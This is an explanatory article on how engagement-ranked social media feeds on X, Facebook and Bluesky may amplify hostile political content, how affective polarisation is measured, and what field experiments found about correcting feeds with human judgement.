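# Can people correct the polarising effects of social media recommendation algorithms?

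## Feeds, polarisation and the places where people can intervene

A social media feed is the list of posts a user sees when opening an app such as Facebook, Instagram or X. On most large platforms a recommendation algorithm, here called the feed algorithm, selects and orders the posts, mainly by predicting which ones the user will click, share, like or answer. Critics worry that this favours hostile political posts, because hostility draws reactions, and that seeing them regularly makes people dislike their political opponents more. Platforms and researchers have tried to correct this with human judgement by asking users what they want to see, paying people to rate posts, letting volunteers review them, or changing the algorithm's goal.

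### What a feed algorithm does

The simplest feed is chronological. It lists posts from the accounts a user follows, newest first, and needs no predictions. Facebook still offers one to users who click "Following", with no recommended content, according to Meta's public description of its ranking, *Facebook Feed AI system* (June 2026).

Facebook's default feed, by contrast, starts with posts shared by the user's friends, groups and followed pages, excluding those flagged for breaking the rules. A lightweight model cuts this pool to about 500. Other models then predict how the user will respond to each post, such as whether they will scroll past it or open the link. The system combines these predictions into a score and ranks the posts by it, with some adjustment to keep a mix of formats. Feeds can also include posts from accounts the user doesn't follow. PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code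 drops*, a trade-press report on the code that X released in January 2026, describes a feed that mixes posts from followed accounts with posts that machine learning finds elsewhere on the platform.

The order of posts in a feed matters because people rarely reach the bottom. Instagram reported that its users in 2016 saw only 30% of the posts in their feeds, according to *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, an essay by the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan for the Knight First Amendment Institute. A platform can therefore hide a post from most people by moving it down, which engineers call demotion.

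Narayanan also notes in his essay that a chronological feed usually means one that shows posts from followed accounts plus whatever those accounts reshare, as Twitter's did until 2016. A furious post can spread widely through such a feed if enough people reshare it. Comparing a ranked feed with a chronological one therefore isolates the effect of prediction, but doesn't measure the effect of resharing or of social media as a whole.

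### The loop, and who can enter it

The actions that a platform records, such as likes, replies, shares, clicks and viewing time, go by the name of engagement. Stray, Halevy and colleagues (2022), in *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems*, define it as ordinary user behaviour "thought to correlate with value" to the user, the platform or someone else. Platforms may care more about revenue or about keeping users happy, but neither goal tells an algorithm which post to show this person now. Engagement does, because every post on the screen produces an immediate record of what the user did with it. Engagement-based ranking uses that record in a loop:

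1. The algorithm scores the available posts, using what this user and similar users did in the past.
2. The posts with the highest scores appear at the top of the feed.
3. The user reacts to some and scrolls past the rest.
4. The platform adds these responses to its records, and its models train on them before they score the next posts.

When someone replies angrily to a post insulting their own party, the platform records a reply, which in many systems raises the predicted chance of replies to similar posts. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) simulates feed and user as a feedback loop. It assumes for simplicity that people engage with what they agree with, but notes that they also engage with what offends or enrages them. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) attributes the problem to the engagement data, which mixes impulsive reactions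 with considered ones and is therefore an unreliable guide to what users value.

*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) separates two worries about this loop. One is that users engage with posts that match their politics, the algorithm supplies more of the same, and views harden. The other is that the feed exposes people to content that is itself polarising, whichever side it comes from. Someone with the first worry will want to add posts from the other side, while someone with the second will want to demote hostile posts and may not care whose they are.

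Users can intervene at the third step of the loop by telling the platform what they want to see, as well as reacting to posts. On Facebook, clicking "Show more" or "Show less" temporarily raises or lowers the score of that post and similar ones. Users can also answer surveys about what they want. Researchers call these answers stated preferences, as opposed to the preferences they infer from behaviour.

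Paid workers intervene earlier. Reviewers decide whether particular posts break the rules, and so whether they stay in the pool. Raters label examples, and engineers use the labels to train a classifier, a model that can label millions more posts. *What are you optimizing for?* (2021) describes building classifiers from such labels as the standard way to engineer values into recommendation. Stray and colleagues work through a hypothetical news service that wants to increase productive political diversity. Raters judge whether sets of articles contain constructive contributions from several perspectives, a model learns to predict their judgements, and the predictions become part of the ranking. A modest number of judgements, along with the raters' blind spots, can therefore affect every feed on the service.

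Crowds of volunteers do similar work. On X, for example, Community Notes contributors write notes that add context to misleading posts and rate one another's notes.

The people who choose the algorithm's goal have the widest reach. They decide which responses it should predict, how much each should count, and what happens when two aims conflict. In the hypothetical news service, a test might show more diversity and less engagement, and staff would have to negotiate which to prioritise. Users and outside researchers seldom take part in that negotiation. Researchers have instead used a browser extension to reorder a consenting user's feed after the platform has selected the posts.

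Strictly speaking, a "human in the loop" is a person who decides individual cases, such as a moderator who must approve a removal before it takes effect. No one could do that for every position in every feed, so the phrase here covers any arrangement in which people's judgements, not just their engagement, change what the feed algorithm shows.

### What affective polarisation is

Affective polarisation is warmth towards one's own political side and dislike of the other. *The Origins and Consequences of Affective Polarization in the United States* (Iyengar, Lelkes and colleagues, 2019) traces it to group identity. People who identify as Democrats or Republicans divide the world into an in-group and an out-group, and psychologists have found that even trivial group labels lead people to favour their own group and feel cooler towards the other.

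Disliking people on the other political side is different from disagreeing with them on issues. Two neighbours can like each other despite disagreeing about taxes and abortion. Political scientists still argue over whether ordinary Americans have moved apart on policy. Iyengar and colleagues regard the two kinds of polarisation as largely distinct, and point out that dislike can grow while differences of opinion shrink.

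Sorting happens when like-minded people gather in the same group, such as a party or a circle of accounts that follow one another. If liberals and conservatives were spread evenly over two parties, and then every liberal moved to one party and every conservative to the other, the parties would look like opposing camps even though nobody had changed their mind. Sorting does seem to increase dislike, since partisans whose ideology, religion and race all line up with their party tend to be more hostile to the other party.

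People also tend to think the other party is more extreme than it is, a false belief that is distinct from dislike but can increase it. Surveys often measure dislike by asking Americans how they would feel about a son- or daughter-in-law from the other party. Their aversion falls sharply when the question specifies that this person rarely talks about politics, so part of what looks like dislike of ordinary opponents is a mistaken picture of who they are. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), a large field test of alternative feed algorithms, accordingly measured support for partisan violence and beliefs about other people's support for it as separate outcomes.

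### How researchers measure it

The usual measure is the feeling thermometer, a survey question that asks people to rate a political group from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Someone who gives their own party 80 and the other party 25 has a gap of 55 points. A change to the feed that reduces the gap by 1.5 points would bring it to 53.5. These starting ratings are plausible. The *Election 2024 Report* found that after the 2024 US election, Democrats rated Democrats at 75.9 on average, while Republicans rated them at 30.3.

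A person's gap could fall to 53.5 because they now rate the other party 26.5, or because they still rate it 25 but have cooled towards their own party, to 78.5. Few people would call the second change reconciliation. The American gap narrowed in this second way between 2012 and 2016, because partisans felt less warmly about their own side. Piccardi and colleagues avoid the ambiguity by reporting only warmth towards the other party. An experimental effect of 1.5 points is also an average, and could mean a slight shift in nearly everyone or a large one in a few.

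In countries with several parties, researchers must also choose how to combine a person's ratings of the rival parties. Boxell, Gentzkow and Shapiro (2024), in *Cross-Country Trends in Affective Polarization*, average the gaps between a person's rating of their own party and of each rival, weighting each gap by the rival's share of supporters. Suppose someone rates their own party 80, a larger rival 40 and a smaller one 10, and the larger rival has three times as many supporters as the smaller. The gaps are 40 and 70, so the weighted score is 0.75 × 40 + 0.25 × 70 = 47.5. If researchers counted only the least-liked party, the score would be 70.

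Because scales differ, researchers often report effects in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely answers are spread within a group. Boxell and colleagues calculated that the average American partisan had a gap of 27.4 points in 1978, with an SD of 26.7. By 2020 the gap had grown by 28.9 points to 56.3, a very large shift of 1.08 SD. A change of 1.5 points is about 0.06 SD on that scale. This conversion applies only to that scale. Stray and colleagues report their main result in SDs of an index that combines thermometers with questions about social distance, so their figure does not translate directly into thermometer points.

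Feed researchers most often put their results in context by comparing them with the same American series. A straight line through the 17 US surveys from 1978 to 2020 rises by 5.6 points a decade, or roughly 0.6 a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.37 to 0.75. At that rate, a 1.5-point reduction undoes about two and a half years of the trend. The conversion is useful but sensitive to the estimated rate. Piccardi and colleagues equate 2.11 degrees with three years, which implies a rate of 0.7 a year and makes 1.5 points closer to two years. The series also doesn't show what caused the rise, and it starts in 1978, whereas social platforms put recommendation algorithms at the centre of their feeds only in the 2010s. The American trend doesn't hold for all countries either. Among the twelve rich democracies that Boxell and colleagues compared, the United States had the steepest increase,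 while polarisation fell over the period as a whole in six, including Britain and Germany.

A low rating on a feeling thermometer may reflect disgust with politicians more than with neighbours who support the other party. An essay from the Hoover Institution that doubts the more alarming accounts of American hatred quotes the question's standard introduction, which asks people to rate "political leaders and other people who are in the news". Tests of unconscious bias and games in which people divide money between supporters of the two parties also show favouritism, but only survey questions go back far enough to show a trend.

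### Whether it does harm

Conflict is a normal part of democracy, and a feed that removed all political anger would also remove much legitimate protest. The concern is disagreement that, as Stray and colleagues describe it, hardens into in-group loyalty and hostility to outsiders. They list harms that scholars attribute to this hardening, including intolerance, political violence and weaker support for democratic norms, but add in a footnote that other scholars find little evidence for the last two.

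*Does Affective Polarization Contribute to Democratic Backsliding in America?* describes the question in that footnote as hotly debated, with some scholars predicting dire consequences, some doubting that dislike weakens democratic norms at all, and a cautious group in between. Kingzette, Druckman and colleagues (2021) argue for concern in *How Affective Polarization Undermines Support for Democratic Norms*. The idea is that people who endorse norms such as checks and balances in the abstract may not apply them to opponents they detest.

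Much of the evidence for harm is correlational, and people who dislike their opponents may differ from others in many ways. Experiments that reduce the dislike and then measure the effects provide stronger evidence, and in the United States they have mostly found no wider benefits. Broockman, Kalla and Westwood ran five of them with 12,341 people and shifted feelings by the equivalent of three decades of change. Attitudes to personal dealings with opponents improved, but they found no evidence of change in many political outcomes. Chu, Stagnaro and colleagues (2023), in *Interventions reducing affective polarization do not improve anti-democratic attitudes*, tested earlier interventions on 8,385 people. Scientific American reported that thinking about a friend from the other party, or learning that its supporters are less extreme than one supposed, reduced polarisation but not antidemocratic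 attitudes, which included support for political violence.

The University of Bergen's *Is political polarization dangerous?* describes an experiment in nine democracies in which some participants named three things they had in common with supporters of the party they liked least. In several countries, including Britain and Poland, the exercise made people warmer towards those supporters, less willing to discriminate against them and more supportive of democratic rights. In the United States it had no clear effect on any of these. The exercise did not change support for aggression against opponents, even when the researchers pooled the results from all nine countries.

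These exercises were all brief, and a decline in hostility that lasted for years might do more. In the United States, where the main feed experiments took place, making people warmer towards opponents probably improves how they treat one another, but nobody has shown that it protects elections or prevents violence.

### Changing the feed and changing minds

A correction can change what people see without changing what they feel. In Stray and colleagues' example of the news service, the plan assumes that users currently see too little diversity and that more diversity would make them more tolerant. The evidence for both assumptions is mixed, so the researchers advise monitoring which articles the system recommends and, separately, using surveys to find out whether polarisation has fallen.

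Changing a feed can affect what people see much more than how they feel about the other party. When Piccardi and colleagues demoted hostile and antidemocratic posts on X for a week, participants' exposure to such posts dropped by 91%, while their warmth towards the other party rose by about two degrees on a 100-degree scale.

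## How an engagement-ranked feed chooses posts

X is the only major social network that has published parts of its recommendation algorithm, according to the Engadget article *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026). Since August 2026, the published code has included the numbers used to rank posts in X's default feed, "For You". This makes X the easiest platform for tracing how a post gets from the candidate pool to the screen.

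### From a few thousand posts to 35

According to JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walk-through of the August code, X's system gathers a few thousand candidate posts when a user opens the feed. These are recent posts from accounts the user follows and posts from other accounts that seem to suit the user's long-term profile and recent activity. The system discards duplicates, posts the user has already seen and posts from accounts the user has blocked or muted (Antipov, 2026, *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, a Russian article on the same code).

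A transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots, then makes about sixty predictions for each remaining post. These include how likely the user is to like, reply to, repost or report the post, copy its link, and follow or mute its author, as well as how many seconds the user will spend looking at it. The predictions for a post don't depend on which other posts are in the pool.

The system combines the sixty predictions into one score, using the formula described below, and then adjusts it. An author's second post keeps 62.5% of its score, the third about 44%, and later ones at least 25%, which stops a prolific account from filling the feed. Posts from accounts the user doesn't follow keep 75% of their score. The system can also lift one little-seen post by a small account to around fifteenth place, and it spaces out similar posts.

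The 50 highest-ranked posts then go through a separate set of safety rules, which can allow a post, put it behind a warning or drop it. Posts from accounts the user doesn't follow face 26 more checks than posts from followed accounts, so some posts may reach only their author's followers. The app displays 35 posts and uses the other 15 to replace any that fail the checks. Software then inserts advertisements and may reorder the posts so that each advertisement appears next to suitable posts.

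### The score

The formula at the centre of this process is short:

score = sum over all actions of (weight × predicted probability)

An action is something the platform can record, such as a like or a reply. The predicted probability is the model's estimate, between 0 and 1, of how likely this user is to take that action on seeing this post. For viewing time, the model predicts a number of seconds instead. The weight is a number that company staff set for each action, positive for actions they want more of and negative for those they want less of, such as reports.

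Suppose a user could see either a friendly post or a hostile one. The user is more likely to like the friendly post and more likely to reply to the hostile one. The probabilities below are invented, but the weights are ones that Twitter (now X) published in 2023. *Engagement Weight Calculator* lists them. The example includes only likes and replies.

| Action | Weight | Friendly post: probability | Friendly post: points | Hostile post: probability | Hostile post: points |
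|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.0500 | 0.04 | 0.0200 |
| Repost | 1 | 0.01 | 0.0100 | 0.01 | 0.0100 |
| Reply | 13.5 | 0.005 | 0.0675 | 0.03 | 0.4050 |
| Score | | | 0.1275 | | 0.4350 |

The hostile post scores more than three times as much, and nearly all its points come from a 3% chance of a reply. If the company cuts the reply weight to 1, the friendly post scores 0.065 and the hostile one 0.060, so the friendly post comes first. The hostile post comes first at any reply weight above 1.2, even though neither the posts nor the user has changed.

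Nothing in the formula refers to hostility. An engineer who wanted livelier conversations might well choose a high reply weight without thinking about politics, and the hostile post would rise as a side effect. Human judgement is already part of engagement-based ranking because, although the model learns the probabilities from data, people choose the weights and can change them quickly.

Each weight multiplies the chance that a particular viewer will like or report a post, not the number of people who have already done so. In X's August 2026 settings, a like has a weight of 0.5 and a report −234. A claim soon spread, wrongly, that one report cancels 468 likes, and X added an explanation to the code the next day, Antipov reports. Reports are on average over a thousand times less likely than likes, so they need a large weight to have much influence on the score. If a user has a 4% chance of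 liking a post and a thousandth of that chance of reporting it, the chance of a like adds 0.02 to the score and the chance of a report subtracts about 0.009.

This also explains part of the high weight on replies. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) reports that replies made up 6.8% of the interactions in a study of 715 American users of X in autumn 2024. With weights of 13.5 for replies and 0.5 for likes, a rise in the probability of a reply counted 27 times as much as an equal rise in the probability of a like. Because replies were rare, this doesn't mean they had 27 times as much influence on the feed as likes.

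### Facebook's points for conversation and anger

In January 2018 Adam Mosseri, then head of Facebook's main feed, News Feed, announced in *Bringing People Closer Together* (Mosseri, 2018) that Facebook would favour posts that "spark conversations and meaningful interactions between people". The company also had a commercial reason for the change, since engagement was falling, according to *What the Facebook Papers Taught Us About Affect and Design*.

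Staff turned the aim into a measure called meaningful social interactions. CNN described an internal note listing the weights for the first half of 2018. A like was worth 1 point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without added text was worth 5, and a "significant" comment, message or reshare was worth 30. To be significant, a comment needed at least five different words or word-like units, so an insult could easily qualify. Facebook could then multiply the total by a figure for how close the two people were, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers, so a significant comment from a stranger would still earn 9 points.

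The best-known of these weights concerns anger. *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021), in the Washington Post, revealed that from 2017 Facebook's algorithm counted an emoji reaction, including "angry", as five likes. Critics thought the headline unfair. Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* objected that the same weight applied to all five new emojis, and the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, added that people used "love" 25 to 30 times as often as "angry". The critics have a point about intent, because Facebook's theory was that posts with many emoji reactions kept people on the site, and nobody has shown that the company set out to reward anger. But an angry reaction did raise a post's score five times as much as a like.

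Facebook took years to stop giving angry reactions five times the weight of likes. Staff proposed lowering the value of emoji reactions in 2019, but the company dropped the idea at the last moment, according to The Hill's *Facebook formula gave anger five times weight of likes, documents show*. In 2020 it cut the weight of reactions to 1.5 likes, and by October 2021 the angry reaction had no weight. The change had no effect on engagement, according to a summary of the Washington Post's article by the software developer Ben Werdmuller.

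These figures are out of date. Meta, Facebook's parent company, says its current system uses thousands of signals, but it has not released the code, so outsiders can't tell how much a comment counts now.

### From Twitter's 2023 code to X's in 2026

Twitter first published its ranking code in 2023. NYU's CSMaP, a social media research centre, reported at the time that the code originally gave a reply a weight of 27 and a repost a weight of 1. Twitter then halved the reply weight to 13.5. A reply that the post's author engaged with had a weight of 75. Another set of numbers circulated, with likes at 30, reposts at 20 and replies at 1, and *Twitter's Recommendation Algorithm* repeats them as ranking parameters. They are not the feed's weights, and anyone who relies on them will wrongly conclude that replies hardly mattered.

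In a 2023 analysis for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan warned that platforms often adjust their weights, so the list would be useful only if Twitter kept it current. Musk had promised to do that, but Social Media Today reported that the company didn't. When Amnesty International (2025) examined X's part in the 2024 racist riots in Britain, it assessed the publicly available algorithm, which may by then have differed from the one in use.

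In January 2026 X published a new system built on the design of Grok, the language model made by Musk's company xAI. Musk's statement that AI alone had run the feed since November 2025 was true of the predictions but not of the weights. PPC Land reported that a transformer had replaced hand-written features in making the predictions, while X described the final score as a weighted combination of those predictions. Early versions of the code were mostly a demonstration and left out the working weights, which X published on 13 August 2026.

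In the August settings, a reply had a weight of 5, the same as quoting a post or sending it in a private message. Following the author had a weight of 4, a repost 1 and a like 0.5. Copying a post's link had the highest weight, 20. The negative weights were −31.2 for blocking the author, −43.2 for clicking "not interested", −58.8 for muting the author and −234 for a report.

The three sets of weights are easier to compare if a like counts as 1 in each:

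| System | Repost | Reply or comment |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook, first half of 2018 | 5 (without added text) | 30 (if "significant") |
| Twitter, 2023, after the correction | 2 | 27 |
| X, August 2026 | 2 | 10, or 40 for some posts by friends |

The figure of 40 comes from a change that X made in July 2026. If two users follow each other and one writes an original post, the reply weight for the other rises from 5 to 20. Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, explained the reason in a post that 404 Media quotes: "The largest contributor of seeing ragebait was the reply predictor". When people replied angrily to posts, the feed had been showing them more of what angered them. Bier called the change a 15-fold boost, but the code adds 15 to the existing 5, which makes it fourfold. He also said, without giving data, that the change had cut ragebait by an order of magnitude. Engadget's *Study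 finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats* (2026) disputes this, based on the reporter's own feed.

Under the August weights, with a reply weight of 5, the friendly post from the earlier example scores 0.085 and the hostile one 0.18. If the hostile post comes from a stranger, the 25% discount lowers its score to 0.135, and it still ranks first. If the friendly post comes from a mutual follow, its reply weight rises to 20 and its score to 0.16, which puts it above the stranger's post. But if both posts come from mutual follows, the hostile one scores 0.63 against 0.16, because the boost applies to replies and the hostile post draws more of them.

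X has kept adjusting the settings since. On 20 October, Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm* reported that Musk had announced changes intended to make the feed rely less on likes, reposts and replies. The weights remain in the code, according to *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a reading of the releases up to early December by a user called Mick. It reports that the weight for "not interested" had moved in steps from −43.2 to −55.72, while the weight for a like had risen from 0.5 to 0.708. The "not interested" penalty had therefore fallen from 86 to 79 times the weight of a like.

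Mick also found two features aimed more directly at provocative posts. One is a label for posts that push people to reply. According to X, "Predicted replies are not counted when ranking this post in the Home timeline." The public code doesn't include the final switch for this label, so Mick could only guess that it was on. X had built the other feature but left it switched off. It would cut the scores of strangers' posts by 70% if they drew unusually many reposts per like or far more link clicks than usual. X calls this measure "negativity".

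The description above relies on X's own account. Keith Coleman, X's vice-president of product, told TechCrunch that outsiders can run parts of the ranking system, according to Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. This lets them test how the published code behaves, but they can't check that X's own servers use the same settings.

### Why platforms use engagement

"Engagement is easy to measure," Ziv Epstein, who led the study of 715 users, said in Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026). Each of the 35 posts that X displays can produce data on dozens of actions. A survey, when X includes one, takes up one place in the feed, and many users will ignore it. Platforms do use survey answers in ranking, but they have far less survey data than engagement data.

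Social networks also have a financial reason to rank by engagement. They earn most of their income from advertising, and a user who stays longer sees more advertisements. The Washington Post called keeping people engaged "the key to Facebook's business". A company that ranks by something else risks people spending less time in the app, though Facebook's experience with the angry reaction suggests that some corrections don't have this effect.

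### What engagement leaves out

A feed that ranks posts by engagement can give a post as many points for a comment that condemns it as for one that praises it. In the autumn of 2018 Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of the publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook about the consequences, as Hagey and Horwitz (2021) reported in the Wall Street Journal. BuzzFeed's post "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying" had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people attacking BuzzFeed for publishing it or arguing with one another about race. Meanwhile, BuzzFeed's articles on self-care and animals struggled to find readers. As a publisher, Peretti had an interest in the outcome, and one post proves little about the whole feed.

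The platform stores the text of every reply, so a classifier could sort angry replies from friendly ones, and staff could give the two kinds different weights. X's label for posts that fish for replies partly does this, but it is based on what the author seems to be doing. Someone who insults the other party without asking for a response may draw just as many angry replies and not get the label.

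Negative feedback fills part of the gap. With the August weights, the hostile post would lose its 0.095 lead over the friendly one if the user were just 0.22 percentage points more likely to click "not interested" on it. Narayanan approved of the high weight on negative feedback in the 2023 code because it lets users improve their feeds with a little effort. But it works only for users who click the button, and those who enjoy arguing have no reason to.

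Viewing time is an even less reliable guide to what people want. Narayanan praised Twitter's 2023 formula for apparently leaving it out, arguing that people stare at trashy posts they would never share. X's formula now includes it, adding 0.004 to a post's score for each second a user is predicted to spend viewing it. At that rate, 12.5 predicted seconds add as much to the score as a 10% chance of a like. The model records viewing time the same way whether the post interested or appalled the user.

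## What engagement ranking amplifies

A high weight on replies can lift a hostile post above a friendly one, but how often this happens on a real platform depends on what people post and how others react. A feed full of angry posts doesn't prove that the algorithm favours anger, because the user may follow angry people. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) cite YouTube as a cautionary example in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. Studies found that viewers often reached extreme channels through subscriptions and links from other sites, after many people had suspected YouTube's recommendations of leading them there step by step. To find out what ranking adds, researchers have to compare a ranked feed with what the same people would have seen without ranking.

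### Anger and hostility on Twitter

Milli and colleagues made that comparison on Twitter in February 2023. They recruited 806 American users through an online panel and had them install a browser extension. It collected the first ten posts of each person's engagement-ranked feed while hiding them from the user. At the same moment, the researchers fetched the ten newest posts from the accounts the person followed. Participants then answered questions about all the posts, usually about twenty, in random order.

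For every post, participants said which emotions the author expressed and which they felt themselves. If they considered a post political, they also said how far left or right it leaned, whether its author was hostile to the opposing side, and whether the post made them feel better or worse about each side. The table shows how the ranked feed differed from the chronological one, measured in standard deviations of the answers about chronological posts.

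| Measure | Ranked feed compared with chronological feed (SD) |
|---|---|
| Author's anger, all posts | +0.47 |
| Author's anger, political posts only | +0.75 |
| Reader's anger, all posts | +0.27 |
| Reader's anger, political posts only | +0.37 |
| Partisanship of the post | +0.24 |
| Author's hostility to the opposing side | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about the other side | −0.17 |
| Reader's feelings about their own side | +0.08 |

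The ranked feed was more emotional in general. Its tweets expressed more sadness and anxiety, and readers came away slightly happier as well as angrier. The researchers had expected readers to feel happier and less angry, because Twitter tested whether its feeds kept people coming back. This was the only one of their five main predictions that failed.

Readers might see hostility in a post because an opponent wrote it, so the researchers also had GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, label the same posts. Its labels gave results in the same direction. The findings also held after a correction for testing 26 outcomes. The sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter's American users as a whole, but the political effects appeared among both left-leaning and right-leaning participants, except that left-leaning users did not feel detectably better about their own side.

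The findings cover only the first ten posts in the feed on one occasion, whereas people view about 30 in a typical session. X has also since replaced the system studied. Within those limits, the findings are good evidence that ranking added anger and hostility beyond what resulted from users' own choices about whom to follow.

### Posts that users would rather not see

Milli and colleagues tested whether the ranked feed picks the posts people would choose themselves, including angry ones, by asking participants whether they wanted to see others like each post. Across all posts, people slightly preferred the ranked feed, by 0.06 SD, but for political posts they preferred the chronological feed, by 0.18 SD. Twitter's own experiments had found that the ranked feed made people spend more time on the platform, so time spent was a poor guide, at least for politics, to what users said they wanted.

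Similarly, Ziv Epstein's study of American X users found that the platform amplified posts that conflicted with users' stated values, and that this affected Democrats more than Republicans. The high weight X gives to replies is a likely cause.

If engagement is a poor measure of what people want, asking them might work better. Milli and colleagues simulated this by re-ranking about twenty posts for each participant, using that participant's own answers. A post scored 1 if the person wanted more like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they didn't, and the ten highest-scoring posts made up the new feed. This feed contained less anger, sadness, anxiety, partisanship and hostility than Twitter's ranked feed, and more happiness.

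Most of the political improvement came from showing readers fewer posts by their opponents. The simulated feed contained fewer attacks on the reader's own side, but about as many on the other side as Twitter's feed. The researchers found no significant difference between the two feeds in how the posts made readers feel about either side. Removing opponents' posts can make a user's feed calmer, but it doesn't improve relations with them.

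A small change to how the researchers broke ties avoided much of this. Many posts tied because participants could give only three answers, and the researchers had broken the ties at random. When they broke ties in favour of posts without hostility, the feed contained far fewer hostile posts and no longer favoured the reader's own side. Both feeds were simulated from a very small pool of posts, half of which Twitter had already picked for engagement. Users might welcome civil posts from opponents if the pool held more of them.

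### The filter bubble

In the simulation, a feed built from users' own wishes showed them less of the other side than Twitter's engagement-ranked feed did in 2023. This suggests that engagement ranking was not the main thing keeping opponents out of sight, contrary to the older fear that algorithms enclose people in a "filter bubble" of views they already hold. However, part of what the engagement-ranked feed showed people from the other side was opponents attacking them.

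The pattern may not hold for other kinds of groups. Milli and colleagues contrast their result with a Facebook study by Agan and colleagues, which defined groups by race or religion. In that study, ranking by engagement increased users' exposure to their own group, and ranking by stated preference reduced it. One possible explanation is that people favour their own race or religion partly by reflex and correct for it when asked to think, whereas they favour their own party on purpose.

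The political mix of a platform's users can also limit what they see, however posts are ranked. Bluesky, a smaller network similar to X, leans heavily to the left. For an experiment there, the psychologist William Brady and his colleagues first planned a feed in which at least a quarter of the political posts would come from the other side. They dropped the quota because it could work only on platforms with enough posts from both sides, and because showing people their opponents' posts might increase hostility.

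### Three feeds for Bluesky

Outside researchers can observe the algorithms of X and Facebook but can't examine their components. Bluesky lets anyone build a feed and analyse every public post. In *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election* (2026), Brady and colleagues built three Bluesky feeds and randomly assigned users to them for eight weeks around the American presidential election of November 2024. They enrolled 2,000 active Bluesky users who identified as Democrats or Republicans, of whom 1,834 opened the assigned feed and 1,475 completed the study.

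The researchers collected about 20 million posts and filtered out spam, bots, hate speech, pornography and anything not in English. The three feeds used this material as follows:

- The chronological feed put the newest posts first. Its posts came from the general stream of everything published on Bluesky, whereas the chronological feed in the Twitter study contained only posts from followed accounts.
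- The engagement-based feed started with the posts that had drawn the most engagement on Bluesky over the past day and week. Software turned each post into a list of numbers that captures its meaning, and then picked the popular posts closest to those the user had liked before.
- The "diversified extremity" feed started from the same predictions but adjusted the ranking of political posts. It demoted posts that were probably toxic, demoted authors who had posted more than five times in 24 hours, and promoted posts that were probably constructive. It left non-political posts alone.

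The third feed is based on the idea that a few very active and very partisan people write most of the toxic political posts, so a feed with fewer of their posts should better reflect the platform's ordinary users. The researchers first called it "representative", but renamed it after a referee objected that it wasn't designed to match the platform's topics or its balance of left and right.

Human judgement enters the third feed through classifiers. Google's Perspective software had learned from conversations that people had labelled, and it estimates the probability that a human rater would call a post toxic, meaning rude or disrespectful enough to drive others out of a discussion. A related classifier does the same for constructive posts. In a pilot, the researchers combined the two estimates with the number of likes:

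score = ln(likes) × (0.965 × T + 1.02 × C) ÷ (T + C)

Here T is the probability that the post is toxic and C the probability that it is constructive. Suppose a toxic post has T = 0.8 and C = 0.1, and a constructive one has T = 0.1 and C = 0.7. The fraction is 0.971 for the toxic post and 1.013 for the constructive one. If the toxic post has 1,000 likes, the constructive one overtakes it at about 750 likes. The formula therefore ranks a constructive post above a toxic one when their likes are close, but leaves a very popular toxic post near the top.

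In the pilot, about 4.3% of the top posts in the engagement feed were toxic, compared with 2.9% of all posts on Bluesky and 2.8% of the top posts in the adjusted feed. These percentages are imprecise because each feed had only about 250 posts, of which roughly ten were toxic in the engagement feed and seven in the adjusted feed. A post calling evangelical Christians "absolutely terrifying" appeared near the top of both feeds.

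That last example shows what the toxicity classifier misses. It detects rudeness, which only partly overlaps with political hostility. It marked as toxic a delighted, sweary announcement that someone had improved the menus of a piece of 3D software, but it can fail to flag a politely worded claim that the other party is a danger to the nation.

### What the three feeds contained

In the full experiment, the engagement-based feed contained more posts about social groups, more moral and emotional language, and more toxic and political posts than the chronological feed. Brady and colleagues also compared each feed with a daily sample of about 100,000 posts from across Bluesky. The chronological feed closely matched the platform as a whole. The engagement-based feed substantially over-represented group-related, moral and emotional posts, and the diversified feed did so less.

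Moral and emotional posts need not be hostile. An apology full of shame or a call to join a march would count. But the increase in toxic posts, found on a different platform with an algorithm whose workings the researchers knew, agrees with the Twitter result.

In every week of the study, posts from accounts the user didn't follow were more toxic than posts from the user's own network. At the peak, 15.8% of posts from outside the network were toxic, compared with 10.0% of posts from within it. This suggests that selecting posts by their popularity across the whole platform brings in more toxicity than drawing on the user's network does, and that a platform could reduce toxicity by recommending fewer posts from outside that network.

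Some of these patterns changed after the election. The diversified feed showed fewer moral, negative, toxic and political posts than the engagement-based feed both before and after the vote. The gap generally narrowed afterwards, but it widened slightly for political posts. The diversified feed also contained fewer posts with positive emotion before the election, but more afterwards. Brady and colleagues suggest that people across the platform were then posting messages of solidarity and reassurance, which the diversified feed was better at finding. This is a guess made after the fact. Activity on Bluesky also rose more than tenfold over the months around the study, and users who joined after 1 September expressed somewhat more moral outrage than earlier users. The newcomers, as well as the vote, may therefore have contributed to the shift.

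The diversified feed was designed to promote constructive posts, but it contained slightly fewer of them than the engagement-based feed. The researchers found two reasons. About a tenth of the posts that the classifier called constructive also expressed moral outrage, typically in an indignant sentence at the end of a reasoned argument, and engagement ranking promoted these for their outrage. The diversified feed also demoted the most prolific authors, whose posts were more constructive than average, though also more toxic. When a feed has several aims, pursuing one may undermine another.

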